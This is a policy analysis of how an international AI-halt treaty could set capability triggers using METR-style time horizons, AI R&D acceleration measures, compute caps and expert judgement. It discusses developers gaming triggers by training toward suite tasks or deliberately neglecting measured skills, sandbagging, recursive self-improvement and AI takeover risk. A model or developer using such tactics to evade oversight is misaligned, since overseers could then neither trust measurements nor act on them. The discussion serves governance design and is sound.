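METR's 2025 comparison found a 50-fold gap between the time horizons for software and computer use. If both horizons double every four months, computer use would cross a given cutoff about 23 months after software. Because the two horizons were growing at similar rates, the delay is the same for a cutoff of four hours, 40 hours or 400 hours. It would be 20 months if both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, and 40 months if both doubled every seven.

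Driving is different because Tesla's horizon doubled only about every 20 months. If a car had a 42-minute horizon in March 2025, software's horizon would have been only 2.4 times as long, a far smaller gap than for computer use. At that rate, the car would still need almost ten years to reach 40 hours, getting there more than eight years after software.

Each doubling of the cutoff lengthens this delay by 16 months, because it makes the software date four months later and the driving date 20 months later. With a cutoff of ten hours the delay would be five and a half years, and with 160 hours almost eleven. The second formula would leave out nearly all of this with either doubling time, because a ratio of 2.4 is only 1.3 doublings.

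So it matters a great deal whether horizons on real work trail benchmark horizons by a fixed ratio or grow more slowly. METR could not tell in 2025, and Naam now argues from 80% horizons that the gap is widening. The 50% horizons also suggest this, since they double every five months on OpenAI's delegated tasks and every 3.6 months on METR's longer tasks. But with errors of one percentage point, the doubling time on OpenAI's tasks could also be 3.6 months, so the data cannot yet settle the question.

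If both horizons doubled every 3.6 months, the horizon for delegated research would reach 40 hours about 15 months after METR's did. If the delegated research horizon instead kept doubling every five months, it would reach 40 hours 21 months after October, when METR's horizon would be about 2,300 hours, more than a working year. A treaty that applied its 40-hour cutoff to delegated research might therefore allow AI that could do a year-long software project from METR's suite, assuming someone had written and timed one.

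### The same model under different cutoffs

Negotiators could also start from a model and ask what number each suite would need for the halt to begin with that model. If GPT-6 Astra marks 40 hours on METR's longer tasks, the equivalents are roughly these:

| Suite | Equivalent cutoff |
|---|---|
| Physics calculations | 720 hours |
| METR's longer tasks | 40 hours |
| Lyptus cyber tasks, 10 million tokens | 25–35 hours |
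| Lyptus cyber tasks, 2 million tokens | 7–11 hours |
| OpenAI's delegated research, no human help | 2.2 hours |
| OSWorld 2.0, every checkpoint met | 65 minutes |

Only the physics result and METR's own figure come from GPT-6 Astra. The computer-use figure comes from Claude Fable 5.1, a close competitor, and OpenAI's figure comes from whichever agents its staff were using in October. The cyber figures extrapolate from early 2026 models to September, using either the Lyptus growth rate or Opus 4.6's ratio between cyber and software tasks. Driving has no comparable figure because nobody has measured GPT-6 Astra on it.

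The numbers at the top and bottom of the table differ by a factor of more than 600. If a negotiator offered to cut the limit from 40 hours to four in return for measuring delegated research instead of METR's tasks, the offer would look like a large concession but would delay the halt.

To convert some other cutoff, multiply it by the ratio of the two horizons:

cutoff on suite B = cutoff on suite A × (horizon on B ÷ horizon on A)

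Kwa and colleagues' working month of 167 hours on METR's tasks would become about 9.2 hours of delegated research. As with the delay formula, this works only if both horizons grow at the same rate. Otherwise the conversion has to allow for how far B will have grown by the time A reaches its cutoff:

cutoff on B = horizon on B × (cutoff on A ÷ horizon on A)^(doubling time on A ÷ doubling time on B)

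If the task horizon doubles every 3.6 months on METR's tasks and every five months on delegated research, the 167-hour cutoff on METR's tasks corresponds to only 6.2 hours of delegated research. If a treaty set the delegated research cutoff at 9.2 hours instead, the halt would start about three months later on those tasks than on METR's.

The conversion also depends on which model is used to calculate it. Claude Opus 5.5's physics horizon is 130 hours, compared with 720 for OpenAI's model. If both models had a 40-hour horizon on METR's tasks, a physics cutoff of 720 hours would stop training when OpenAI's model appeared but not when Anthropic's did.

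## Which domain a halt agreement should measure

Negotiators can convert a cutoff from one suite to another, but they still have to choose a suite based on what they want the halt to prevent. A government that fears AI will improve itself faster than anyone can respond would test it on AI research. One that fears attacks on its hospitals or power grid would test it on hacking, and one that fears AI could take over most human work, or take power, would test it on broad, messy tasks. Many researchers would use expert judgement or limits on computation instead of a task horizon.

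### AI research and engineering

AI research differs from other work because an AI that is good at it helps build its successor. If each model shortens the wait for the next, governments have less time to respond to each one. If a halt began even a few months late, much of the advance could already have happened. An AI equally good at preparing tax returns might put accountants out of work, but it would not speed up AI development in the same way.

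Scher and colleagues add that a model able to do much of AI research by itself could find more efficient algorithms and so make up for a limit on chips. Once such a model exists, banning further training is no longer enough. Inspectors also have to control what people run on their chips, which is much more intrusive. Scher and colleagues therefore want AI development to stop before AI can automate it.

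Some people who build the models share the worry. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki hopes for a slowdown, and that OpenAI's agents now do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do.

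#### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until recently this feedback loop was mainly a forecast. The best public evidence that it has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR worked. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens.

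METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it. If that guess is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

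The size of the effect is very uncertain. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. At 1.4, AI would have sped up progress by only about a third. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

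Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate, but Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Relying on such evidence would be a serious weakness in a treaty, since the Chinese government would be unlikely to stop training on the basis of evidence that an American company had redacted.

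On the other hand, METR does not seem to have sought a dramatic result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz also points out that the change is hard to see in public models, because their scores could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos rather than a faster underlying rate. The scores of unreleased models rule that out. A government that tested only released products could have missed the acceleration.

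#### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than two. A model's ability depends on the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Call them c for computation and a for algorithms. If total growth doubles while c stays the same, the new growth rate of algorithms has to be

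a′ = 2(c + a) − c = 2a + c

This is 3a if computation previously contributed as much as algorithms, and 2.5a if it contributed half as much. Cotra also estimates 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of each. Making discoveries two to three times faster with the same computation then requires four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates a speed-up of about ten, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, of 12-fold.

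The result depends heavily on how much labour matters relative to experiments. Under Cotra's assumption, labour has to increase about sixfold for discoveries to come 2.5 times as fast. The required increase would be fourfold if labour mattered twice as much as experiments, and almost sixteenfold if it mattered half as much.

The informal reports from staff don't help much in choosing between these figures. METR (2026) considered the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report weak evidence, partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

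In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) is more cautious than Cotra about where this leads. Davidson splits the feedback loop into three links: better models supply more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. METR's findings suggest that the first link is much stronger than Davidson had thought. They also show that extra labour is useful even when computing power does not grow faster. However, a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow research later. The third link looks only slightly stronger than before.

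Davidson therefore expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but thinks the evidence does not yet settle whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even if it didn't, full automation would make progress two to three times faster, which Davidson believes society could not handle. So the case for measuring AI research does not depend on continued acceleration.

#### Measuring the work instead of the tasks

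A treaty could also track automation without giving AI any test tasks. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing the share of the company's research that AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computation. Anthropic used the first measure to estimate that Claude led 26% of the work in August.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's part in its own research. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 research tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part in it on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. AI at least collaborated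 on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely alone. Claude led 26% of the work, up from below 1% in February.

Even if Claude had completed its 26% instantly, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast, assuming AI made no difference to the rest. A twofold acceleration therefore requires AI to speed up much of the work that people still lead. The percentage is clearly flawed as a trigger because Claude is grading its own work. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor the figures, which would help, but comparing two companies that divide their work into tasks differently would still be hard.

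Counting code is even less informative. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this figure that, if lines of code are as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

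Randomised experiments would be more convincing, but they are becoming difficult to run. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that METR began in August 2025 to compare work with and without AI. Many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, so the trial probably missed some of the people AI helps most. Some who did take part ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

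METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

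The pilot measures the gain from replacing one model with another, so the gain over working without AI could be much larger or, if Opus 4.6 slowed people down, smaller. It also covers a single task with a clear score, the kind of task AI does best. Still, a factor of 1.8 is large for two models released a few months apart. Treaty inspectors could repeat the experiment with each new model and multiply the gains, although the errors would compound.

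#### If research judgement lags

AI could become very good at engineering tasks with checkable results while remaining poor at deciding what to work on. In November, METR's staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports. METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and the company expects overall progress to lag behind its figures for agent use because of bottlenecks. If judgement is the bottleneck, a halt triggered by a horizon on engineering tasks would begin long before AI could improve itself.

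One objection is that Anthropic's progress accelerated anyway. People can supply the judgement while AI does the rest, and METR had already criticised Anthropic in May for overlooking the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

This reply is good but incomplete, because METR measured the acceleration with benchmarks made up mostly of well-specified tasks. Companies can train models directly on such tasks, so the scores may have grown faster than the abilities that benchmarks miss. Relying on people for judgement also limits how much AI can speed up research. If a researcher used to spend one day in five on decisions that AI can't speed up, AI could never make them more than five times as fast. Cotra's tenfold estimate would require such decisions to have taken less than a tenth of researchers' time. Either the estimate is too high or AI already helps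 with some of the judgement.

There is some evidence that it does. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing a next step is a much smaller decision than choosing a research programme, but researchers spend much of their day making such choices.

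A suite of engineering tasks would therefore give a reasonable early warning. If the halt began only once AI also had good research judgement, it might come well after the acceleration it was meant to prevent.

#### Why not use the acceleration itself?

Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing risk as its models improve. According to Cotra, a model meets it when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. This threshold doesn't require a task suite, and it is much closer to what people fear than a threshold of 40 hours of software work.

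People with good information have disagreed about whether the company has reached the threshold. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, and that it was less confident of this because its task-based tests had begun to saturate. In November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that even the models of mid-July had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed with Anthropic that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe, so crossing such a threshold does not prove that a model is dangerous.

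A growth rate also takes time to measure. METR's figure of 1.9 describes the 12 months up to October 2026, so half of the faster progress had probably happened by the spring. A horizon has the advantage that a task suite can show a new model is able to do research before its developer has spent a year using it, provided the suite has tasks that the best models still fail. METR's September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 included one candidate for such a task, a low-budget version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

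### Cyber attacks and biological weapons

A trigger based on dangerous attacks has a political advantage because governments already agree that some attacks are dangerous. An official who thinks superintelligence is science fiction can still see why nobody should have a machine that shuts down hospitals or helps design a virus. The Conditional AI Safety Treaty therefore includes misuse among its grounds for a pause.

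But governments need not respond to such an ability by halting all frontier training. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests, restrict it to approved customers, or let defenders use it first to find and fix flaws. A general halt would do none of this, and it would leave the dangerous model in place while stopping developers from training better models for medicine or physics.

But limits on use depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Refusals and customer checks do little if someone steals it, or if a company releases an equally capable one for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues also argue that some technologies favour the attacker however hard defenders work, and give biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders could eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers may get capable AI before defenders have secured everything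 that matters.

The argument for a halt is therefore stronger for biology than for hacking. A software company can release a fix overnight, but nobody can do that for the human immune system. Scher and colleagues nonetheless think humanity would probably survive even very serious misuse, and they consider an AI takeover a greater danger because it would be permanent.

A time horizon is least useful for biology. Someone trying to make a weapon might need only one piece of advice that an expert could give in five minutes, so the length of the tasks an AI can do is a poor measure of how much it would help. The controlled trials that Luca Righetti recommends would be far better evidence. Righetti helped run one in biology and published lessons from it, which METR's *Notes* list.

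Hacking is much better suited to measurement by time horizon. A halt based on cyber tasks might start at about the same time as one based on general software tasks, but the grounds for ending it would differ. If governments stopped training because of cyber attacks, companies could reasonably expect to resume once defences had improved, whereas better defences would not justify resuming if governments had stopped because AI was starting to improve itself.

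### Broad, messy work

An AI that tried to take power would have to cope with unclear goals, opponents and plans that go wrong, as would an AI that replaced most office workers. On this view, an agent that scores very well on tidy tests but can't run a small business is unlikely to be a threat by itself, and a treaty should measure the ability to handle messy tasks, which tests usually leave out. Companies would also find it harder to train models for such a broad test.

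Nobody has formally proposed this as a treaty trigger, but it has some sympathisers. Nathan Witkin argues in the Transformer essay that METR's benchmark isn't designed well enough for the role it has acquired, and Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. The AI Futures Project's Automated Coder milestone is similar, because it depends on whether AI can replace people in real jobs.

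The main objection is that models may become capable of messy work late. The models Hong tested were still failing Epoch AI's employee standard in the month METR reported Anthropic's acceleration, so a government that measured only messy work would have had no reason to act.

How much this matters depends on how long the dangerous stage lasts. Lifland and colleagues give an illustrative gap of 18 months between the Automated Coder and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all intellectual work, if nobody slows development. At the growth rates calculated from OpenAI's records, AI would reach a 40-hour horizon on delegated research 15 to 21 months after reaching it on METR's tasks. The two periods are about equally long, though they may not start at the same time. If a treaty halted development only once AI reached the set horizon on messy work, the halt could therefore begin near the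 end of the stage it was meant to prevent.

Supporters could answer that a late halt is right if AI can't take power without these abilities. That answer would be persuasive if the abilities improved slowly and visibly, but much less so if automated research could produce them within a few months.

Scoring is the other problem. Suppose a suite had 50 tasks with six attempts at each, and three people each spent four hours grading every attempt. Grading one model would take 3,600 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work. A government could afford that, but 20 graders would still need more than a month, and the company could dispute every grade.

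### Halting without a horizon

The problem Scher and colleagues see with any capability trigger is that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear. A model's abilities can be tested only after it has been trained, which may be too late. For this reason, and because monitoring gets harder as more chips spread around the world, they would set conservative limits on computation soon.

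Better algorithms steadily weaken a cap on training computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about 15 months, a training run under their 10^24 FLOP cap could match one that had needed 4 × 10^24 FLOP, as DeepSeek-R1 did. A single invention can also cause a large drop at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, though that restriction is much harder to verify than a count of chips.

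METR's assessment supports both sides of this dispute. Faster growth in training computation did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, so a government that tracked only this growth rate would have seen nothing unusual. But a strict cap on training computation in force since 2025 would have prevented the large training runs that produced the models now doing the research.

Lifland and colleagues suggest rules that fall between a fixed cap and a test of ability, and that don't require anyone to agree on what AI can do. Companies might have to use at least 70% of their computation to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, which would leave little for building better models. Or they might have to use only models at least nine months old for AI research. This delay would have more effect when progress was fast, because nine months at twice the old pace brings as much progress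 as 18 months did before.

For the longer term, Lifland and colleagues prefer expert judgement. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk each company was creating, and governments would average the estimates and enforce a maximum. In their example, running at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and careful regulation could reduce it to 40%. They calculate that this works out to roughly 1% per company per month for three companies. They acknowledge that this is an enormous risk to permit. The method would at least reward a company for making its AI safer, whereas a horizon limit would apply equally to safe and unsafe models of the same ability.

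Assessors may be wrong or biased, or may give in to pressure, and nobody could easily prove it. METR's time at Anthropic gives a fair idea of these problems. Even with eleven weeks of unusually good access, METR would not have been surprised by an acceleration of either 1.3 or three times. Anthropic called off a planned check of how it divided its computation between safety and capabilities. It also offered a job to one member of METR's team, who declined, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. To its credit, METR disclosed all this voluntarily, but rival governments would be far less trusting.

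### Too early or too late

No trigger will start a halt at exactly the right moment, so negotiators also have to compare the costs of missing it in either direction:

| What the agreement uses | If the halt comes too early | If the halt comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and engineering | The world loses AI's help with safety research, while unused chips pile up that could drive very rapid progress if the agreement collapsed | Progress may already be too fast for inspectors to follow |
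| Cyber attacks and biological weapons | The world loses better models for science and defence because of a danger that narrower rules might have controlled | Attackers already have the model; people can repair most software, but perhaps not contain a pandemic |
| Broad, messy work | The world loses AI that could do much of its office work | AI that can act independently may already exist |
| A limit on computation | The world loses useful models that were not dangerous | Better algorithms have made runs below the limit dangerous |
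| Expert judgement | A mistaken or politically motivated assessment stops a safe company | Companies have persuaded the assessors to wait |

A simple model shows how these costs should affect the timing. Suppose that every month a halt comes too early costs E, and every month it comes too late costs L. The total expected cost is lowest if the halt begins when

probability that the danger has already arrived = E / (E + L)

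If stopping a month too late is as bad as stopping a month too early, governments should stop when the probability that the danger has arrived reaches 50%. If it is nine times as bad, they should stop at 10%. Stopping late is probably worst for AI research, where each month's delay could allow more progress than the last, so the trigger for AI research needs the largest safety margin. Governments could accept a higher probability for hacking, where much of the damage is repairable.

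The formula also helps explain why people who fear extinction rarely want a horizon trigger. If being late is a thousand times as bad as being early, the halt should begin when the probability of danger reaches about 0.1%, and no present test could rule out danger with that much confidence. Scher and colleagues, who consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, would stop now. A horizon trigger appeals to people who think that stopping early has a substantial downside and that a test can give them enough warning.

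The model leaves out some benefits and drawbacks of halting early. Lifland and colleagues think time is most valuable late in AI development, when capable AI could help with safety research, so halting too soon may waste political support. But an early start gives officials practice and sets a precedent. Governments that plan to halt later may also change their minds.

Several of these disputes are about measurable facts. Companies could estimate AI's effect on their own progress by withholding it from randomly chosen projects, though Becker and colleagues' experience suggests that staff would object. Trials can show whether AI helps novices make a weapon, and security agencies can record how quickly defenders repair the flaws that AI finds. Repeated tests would show whether horizons on messy work stay a constant fraction of those on tidy work. But it may be impossible to learn whether a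 shortage of computation will eventually slow automated research without letting that research continue.

No measurement will determine how much worse it is to halt too late than too early, or how large a chance of catastrophe is acceptable in exchange for better medicine. The probability that a highly capable AI would escape control is also largely a judgement for now, since nobody has built one. A government that gives most weight to this risk has good reason to measure AI research, and to set the cutoff low enough that the halt begins while people still do most of that research. A government more worried about a pandemic should focus on biology trials and access controls, because it would learn very little about that danger from a 40-hour software horizon.

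## Writing a task suite into an agreement

Governments with different fears will want to measure different kinds of work. They could compromise by naming several task suites in the treaty, but they would then need a rule for combining the results.

### Combining several suites

Suppose a model has a horizon of 40 hours on software, two hours on research and ten minutes on office work, and the treaty sets a cutoff of 24 hours for all three. If one crossing is enough, the halt begins at once because of the software result. If all three horizons have to cross, training continues. It also continues if the treaty uses the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three horizons multiplied together:

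(40 × 2 × 1/6)^(1/3) ≈ 2.4 hours

The ordinary average is higher, at 14 hours, but nearly all of that comes from software. A software horizon of 70 hours would raise the average to the cutoff even if the model got no better at anything else.

The table shows how long each rule would delay the halt if all three horizons doubled every four months:

| Halt begins when | Present value | Wait | Software horizon by then |
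|---|---|---|---|
| Any horizon crosses | 40 hours | None | 40 hours |
| The ordinary average crosses | 14 hours | 3 months | 68 hours |
| The geometric mean crosses | 2.4 hours | 13 months | 405 hours |
| Two of the three cross | 2 hours | 14 months | 480 hours |
| All three cross | 10 minutes | 29 months | 5,760 hours |

A treaty that halted development only when all three horizons reached the cutoff would therefore permit AI that could do nearly three working years of software development. The halt would come far later if AI improved slowly at one kind of work. If the office horizon doubled only every 20 months, as Tesla's driving horizon did, it would take 12 years to reach the cutoff, but the geometric mean would cross only about five months later than in the table.

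Requiring every condition to be met also gives opponents of a halt more to dispute. Anthropic's acceleration threshold, for example, requires both that progress has sped up and that AI is a plausible cause, but as Cotra notes, the public can't read METR's reasons for crediting AI. A company or state that controls the evidence for one condition can delay the halt.

Halting when any one suite crosses the limit has the opposite weakness, because each extra suite adds another chance of a false alarm. If a model's true horizon were 12 hours on every suite, and each suite had METR's usual error of about a factor of two, one suite would wrongly show more than 24 hours about 2.5% of the time. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 7% with three suites and 22% with ten.

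The geometric mean is less sensitive to a single error, but a company can exploit it by keeping its model's horizon low in one suite. If the office horizon in the example fell from ten minutes to one, the mean would drop by more than half and the halt would come more than four months later. If the model failed every task in one suite, its horizon there and the mean would both be zero, however well it did in the other suites.

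The mean also counts every tenfold increase equally, although some are much easier for AI than others. Nguyen and Fithian describe the Epoch Capabilities Index as an alternative that can merge many benchmarks because it doesn't convert ability into human time. Negotiators who want a single combined score might do better with an index like that, but its units would mean little to the public.

#### Separate cutoffs and an early warning

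If every suite has the same cutoff, the suites on which AI does worst hardly affect when the halt begins. Governments could instead set limits of 24 hours for software, four for research and one for office work, and halt development when a model crosses any of them. The model in the example would be at 167% of the software limit, 50% of the research limit and 17% of the office limit. Governments would need to justify each limit separately on grounds of danger. Otherwise negotiators might trade hours on one suite for hours on another, as if an hour meant the same on both.

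Separate cutoffs seem the best of these options because they let each government guard against the danger it fears most without waiting for unrelated abilities to improve. To limit false alarms, the treaty could first suspend training, then require a second measurement on fresh tasks before the halt became permanent.

An early-warning tier would give inspectors time to prepare. The two compute thresholds that Scher and colleagues propose work this way. In a horizon agreement, a developer whose model reached a six-hour horizon on software tasks could be required to report new training runs and admit inspectors, and training would have to stop at 24 hours. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, inspectors would have about seven months' warning.

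A narrower gap might give no warning. The best models' horizon more than doubled in the two and a half months between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. If the warning tier began at 12 hours, a model at 11 hours would not trigger it, and a successor that improved by the same factor would reach almost 25 hours.

Warnings also depend on someone testing every model. METR tells readers not to treat its series as a complete record of the most capable models. As of spring 2026, it had published no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. A treaty's testing body could not skip models when it was short of staff, as an independent nonprofit can.

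#### Which number counts

The treaty must also specify whether the halt depends on the best estimate of a horizon or on one end of its interval. With a 24-hour cutoff, the upper end of Opus 4.6's interval, 66 hours, would have started a halt in February 2026, but the best estimate and the lower end would not have.

Using the lower end would reward governments for keeping the test imprecise, although it sounds fair to companies because it demands strong evidence before stopping them. A government opposed to a halt could refuse to pay for new long tasks, which would keep the interval wide and its lower end low. Using the upper end would give the same government a reason to pay for better tests, because more long tasks would bring the upper end down, as they did when METR retested Opus 4.5.

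Requiring both a 50% and an 80% horizon above set levels would not help much either. METR gets both from the same fitted curve, so they are not independent tests. On METR's first suite, Opus 4.5 had a much longer 50% horizon than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (4 hours 49 minutes compared with 2 hours 53 minutes) but a slightly shorter 80% horizon (27 minutes compared with 32). An agreement that required both could have missed a large improvement on long tasks.

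### Training towards the tasks or away from them

If a halt depended on a task suite, companies would reconsider what they trained their models to do. Finke expects organisations with money at stake to work towards any written condition for relaxing an agreement, regardless of its purpose, while others might work to keep the restrictions in place. When the condition starts a halt instead of ending one, companies that want to continue development have a reason to keep their models from meeting it.

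AI companies currently train heavily on programming, partly because they can sell it and partly because a program can grade it. METR points out that an automatically graded suite would overestimate real ability unless it were more realistic than the tasks companies build for their own training, which is hard to achieve. A trigger based on an automatically graded suite would tend to go off early, when models were still weak at other work.

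A government that wants a large safety margin might accept that, but the agreement would also let one company halt AI development for everyone. A leading developer that expected its rivals to catch up could train its next model on tasks resembling those in the suite, cross the cutoff and keep its lead for as long as the halt lasted.

Neglect is harder to deal with. A company could leave the measured skills out of training and improve its models in other areas. This differs from sandbagging because the model really would be bad at the test. The company might still add the missing skills quickly with a little extra training after the inspectors left. To guard against this, inspectors could train a copy of the model on similar tasks before testing it, but they would need much deeper access than companies usually give outsiders.

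Developers would lose more by neglecting some fields than others. A developer that let its model fall behind in programming would lose customers, whereas one that neglected hacking might lose few and could call it a safety measure. This is a reason to measure software tasks rather than a narrower suite. It is also a reason to halt when any of several horizons crosses the limit, since a developer would then have to neglect every measured field to avoid a halt.

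#### Fourteen tasks

METR's own data may contain an accidental case of neglect. Late in 2025, a critic of the METR graph pointed out that the best models' horizons had been between one and four hours all year, a range in which the first suite had only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks between one and two hours but none between two and four, so the fitted curve put its horizon at just under an hour. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them hacking puzzles. The critic suspected that Anthropic had avoided training the model on hacking because it was dangerous. Nobody has confirmed this, but if it is true, a safety decision about one skill shortened the model's measured horizon for software in general.

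The critic also argued that the suite was easy to game. METR had published a short description of every HCAST task, sorted by task length, so a company could pay contractors to write similar problems for training. With so few tasks in the range, one or two extra successes would noticeably lengthen the measured horizon.

Fourteen tasks between one and four hours long cover two doublings, or seven tasks per doubling. If their lengths are evenly spread, each additional task solved raises the horizon by roughly a seventh of a doubling, or 10%, so a company would have to solve seven more tasks to double its result. An effect this small could not create a trend that has lasted six years, but two tasks could easily decide whether a model was above or below a treaty's limit.

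In January 2026, METR conceded much of this in a reply written by one of the main researchers behind the original study. The researcher explained that METR means its error bars to be taken literally. Opus 4.5's interval on the first suite ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher did not know whether the true value was nearer 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The shortage of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because all the models attempt the same tasks, but METR sees little point in caring whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

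METR stands by the long-run growth rate, which it considers more important than any single model's horizon. Understanding AI reports that when Opus 4.6 came out, David Rein of METR repeated the warning about noise, writing, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

The reply convincingly defends METR's research, but a treaty depends on the horizon's level. The treaty's drafters should therefore set a minimum suite size in the text, such as a number of tasks per doubling of task length on both sides of the cutoff. With 50 tasks per doubling, each task would move the horizon by only about 1.4%.

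The critic also reproduced METR's growth trend using only each model's overall score and a fixed slope, without knowing which tasks the model had solved. An agreement could therefore set its limit as the percentage of tasks solved on a fixed list instead of a number of hours. This could simplify the drafting because the legal text would not need to include the fitting method, and a correction like the one METR made in March 2026 could not move a model across the limit. But a percentage set for one list means nothing on another, so the limit would not carry over when the tasks had to be replaced.

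### Secret tasks and suspicious governments

Evaluators usually keep test tasks secret so that developers can't train models on them. METR keeps most of its tasks private and uses a separate small set to choose the agent software before the main measurement. When it tests an open-weight model on someone else's servers, it requires a provider that keeps no record of the data. Models that run only on their developer's computers are a bigger worry for a treaty, because testing them exposes the tasks to the developer. Inspectors could run those models on neutral hardware, but the developer would then have to trust them with the model weights, its most valuable property.

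States will want to inspect a test that can shut down one of their largest industries. A government that cannot see the tasks may suspect that they favour a rival's models, that the human completion times are wrong or that some tasks are broken. It may be right about the times and the broken tasks, since METR has had to remove or revise dozens of its tasks.

Random inspection is a compromise. Suppose the suite has 300 tasks and each government may examine 30, chosen at random after the testing body has fixed the full list. If a tenth of the tasks were faulty, the chance of finding none among the 30 would be less than 4%. The inspected tasks would be unusable afterward, because the government could pass them on to its companies. Replacing 30 tasks of 40 hours each, with three people timed on each one, would take at least 3,600 hours of work. The testing body could do this once a year but perhaps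 not after every disputed result.

The testing body could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each task in advance, a short code that would change if anyone altered the task but would not reveal its contents. When the body later retired and published the task, every government could check that it was the one used. Fingerprints would guard against tampering, but not against an unfair choice of tasks.

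METR's assessment of Anthropic shows how testers can handle a developer's secrets. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A treaty's inspectors should have at least these rights. A hostile government could then see exactly which parts of a finding it was being asked to take on trust, though this would not persuade it that the finding was correct.

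Choosing the testers jointly may matter more than any of these devices. If American and Chinese experts each wrote half the tasks and timed people on the other side's half, neither government would see the whole suite, and each would have some protection against bias. Each side would still know its own half, so the body would have to report scores on each half separately to show whether a model did far better on its own country's tasks.

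### Replacing the suite

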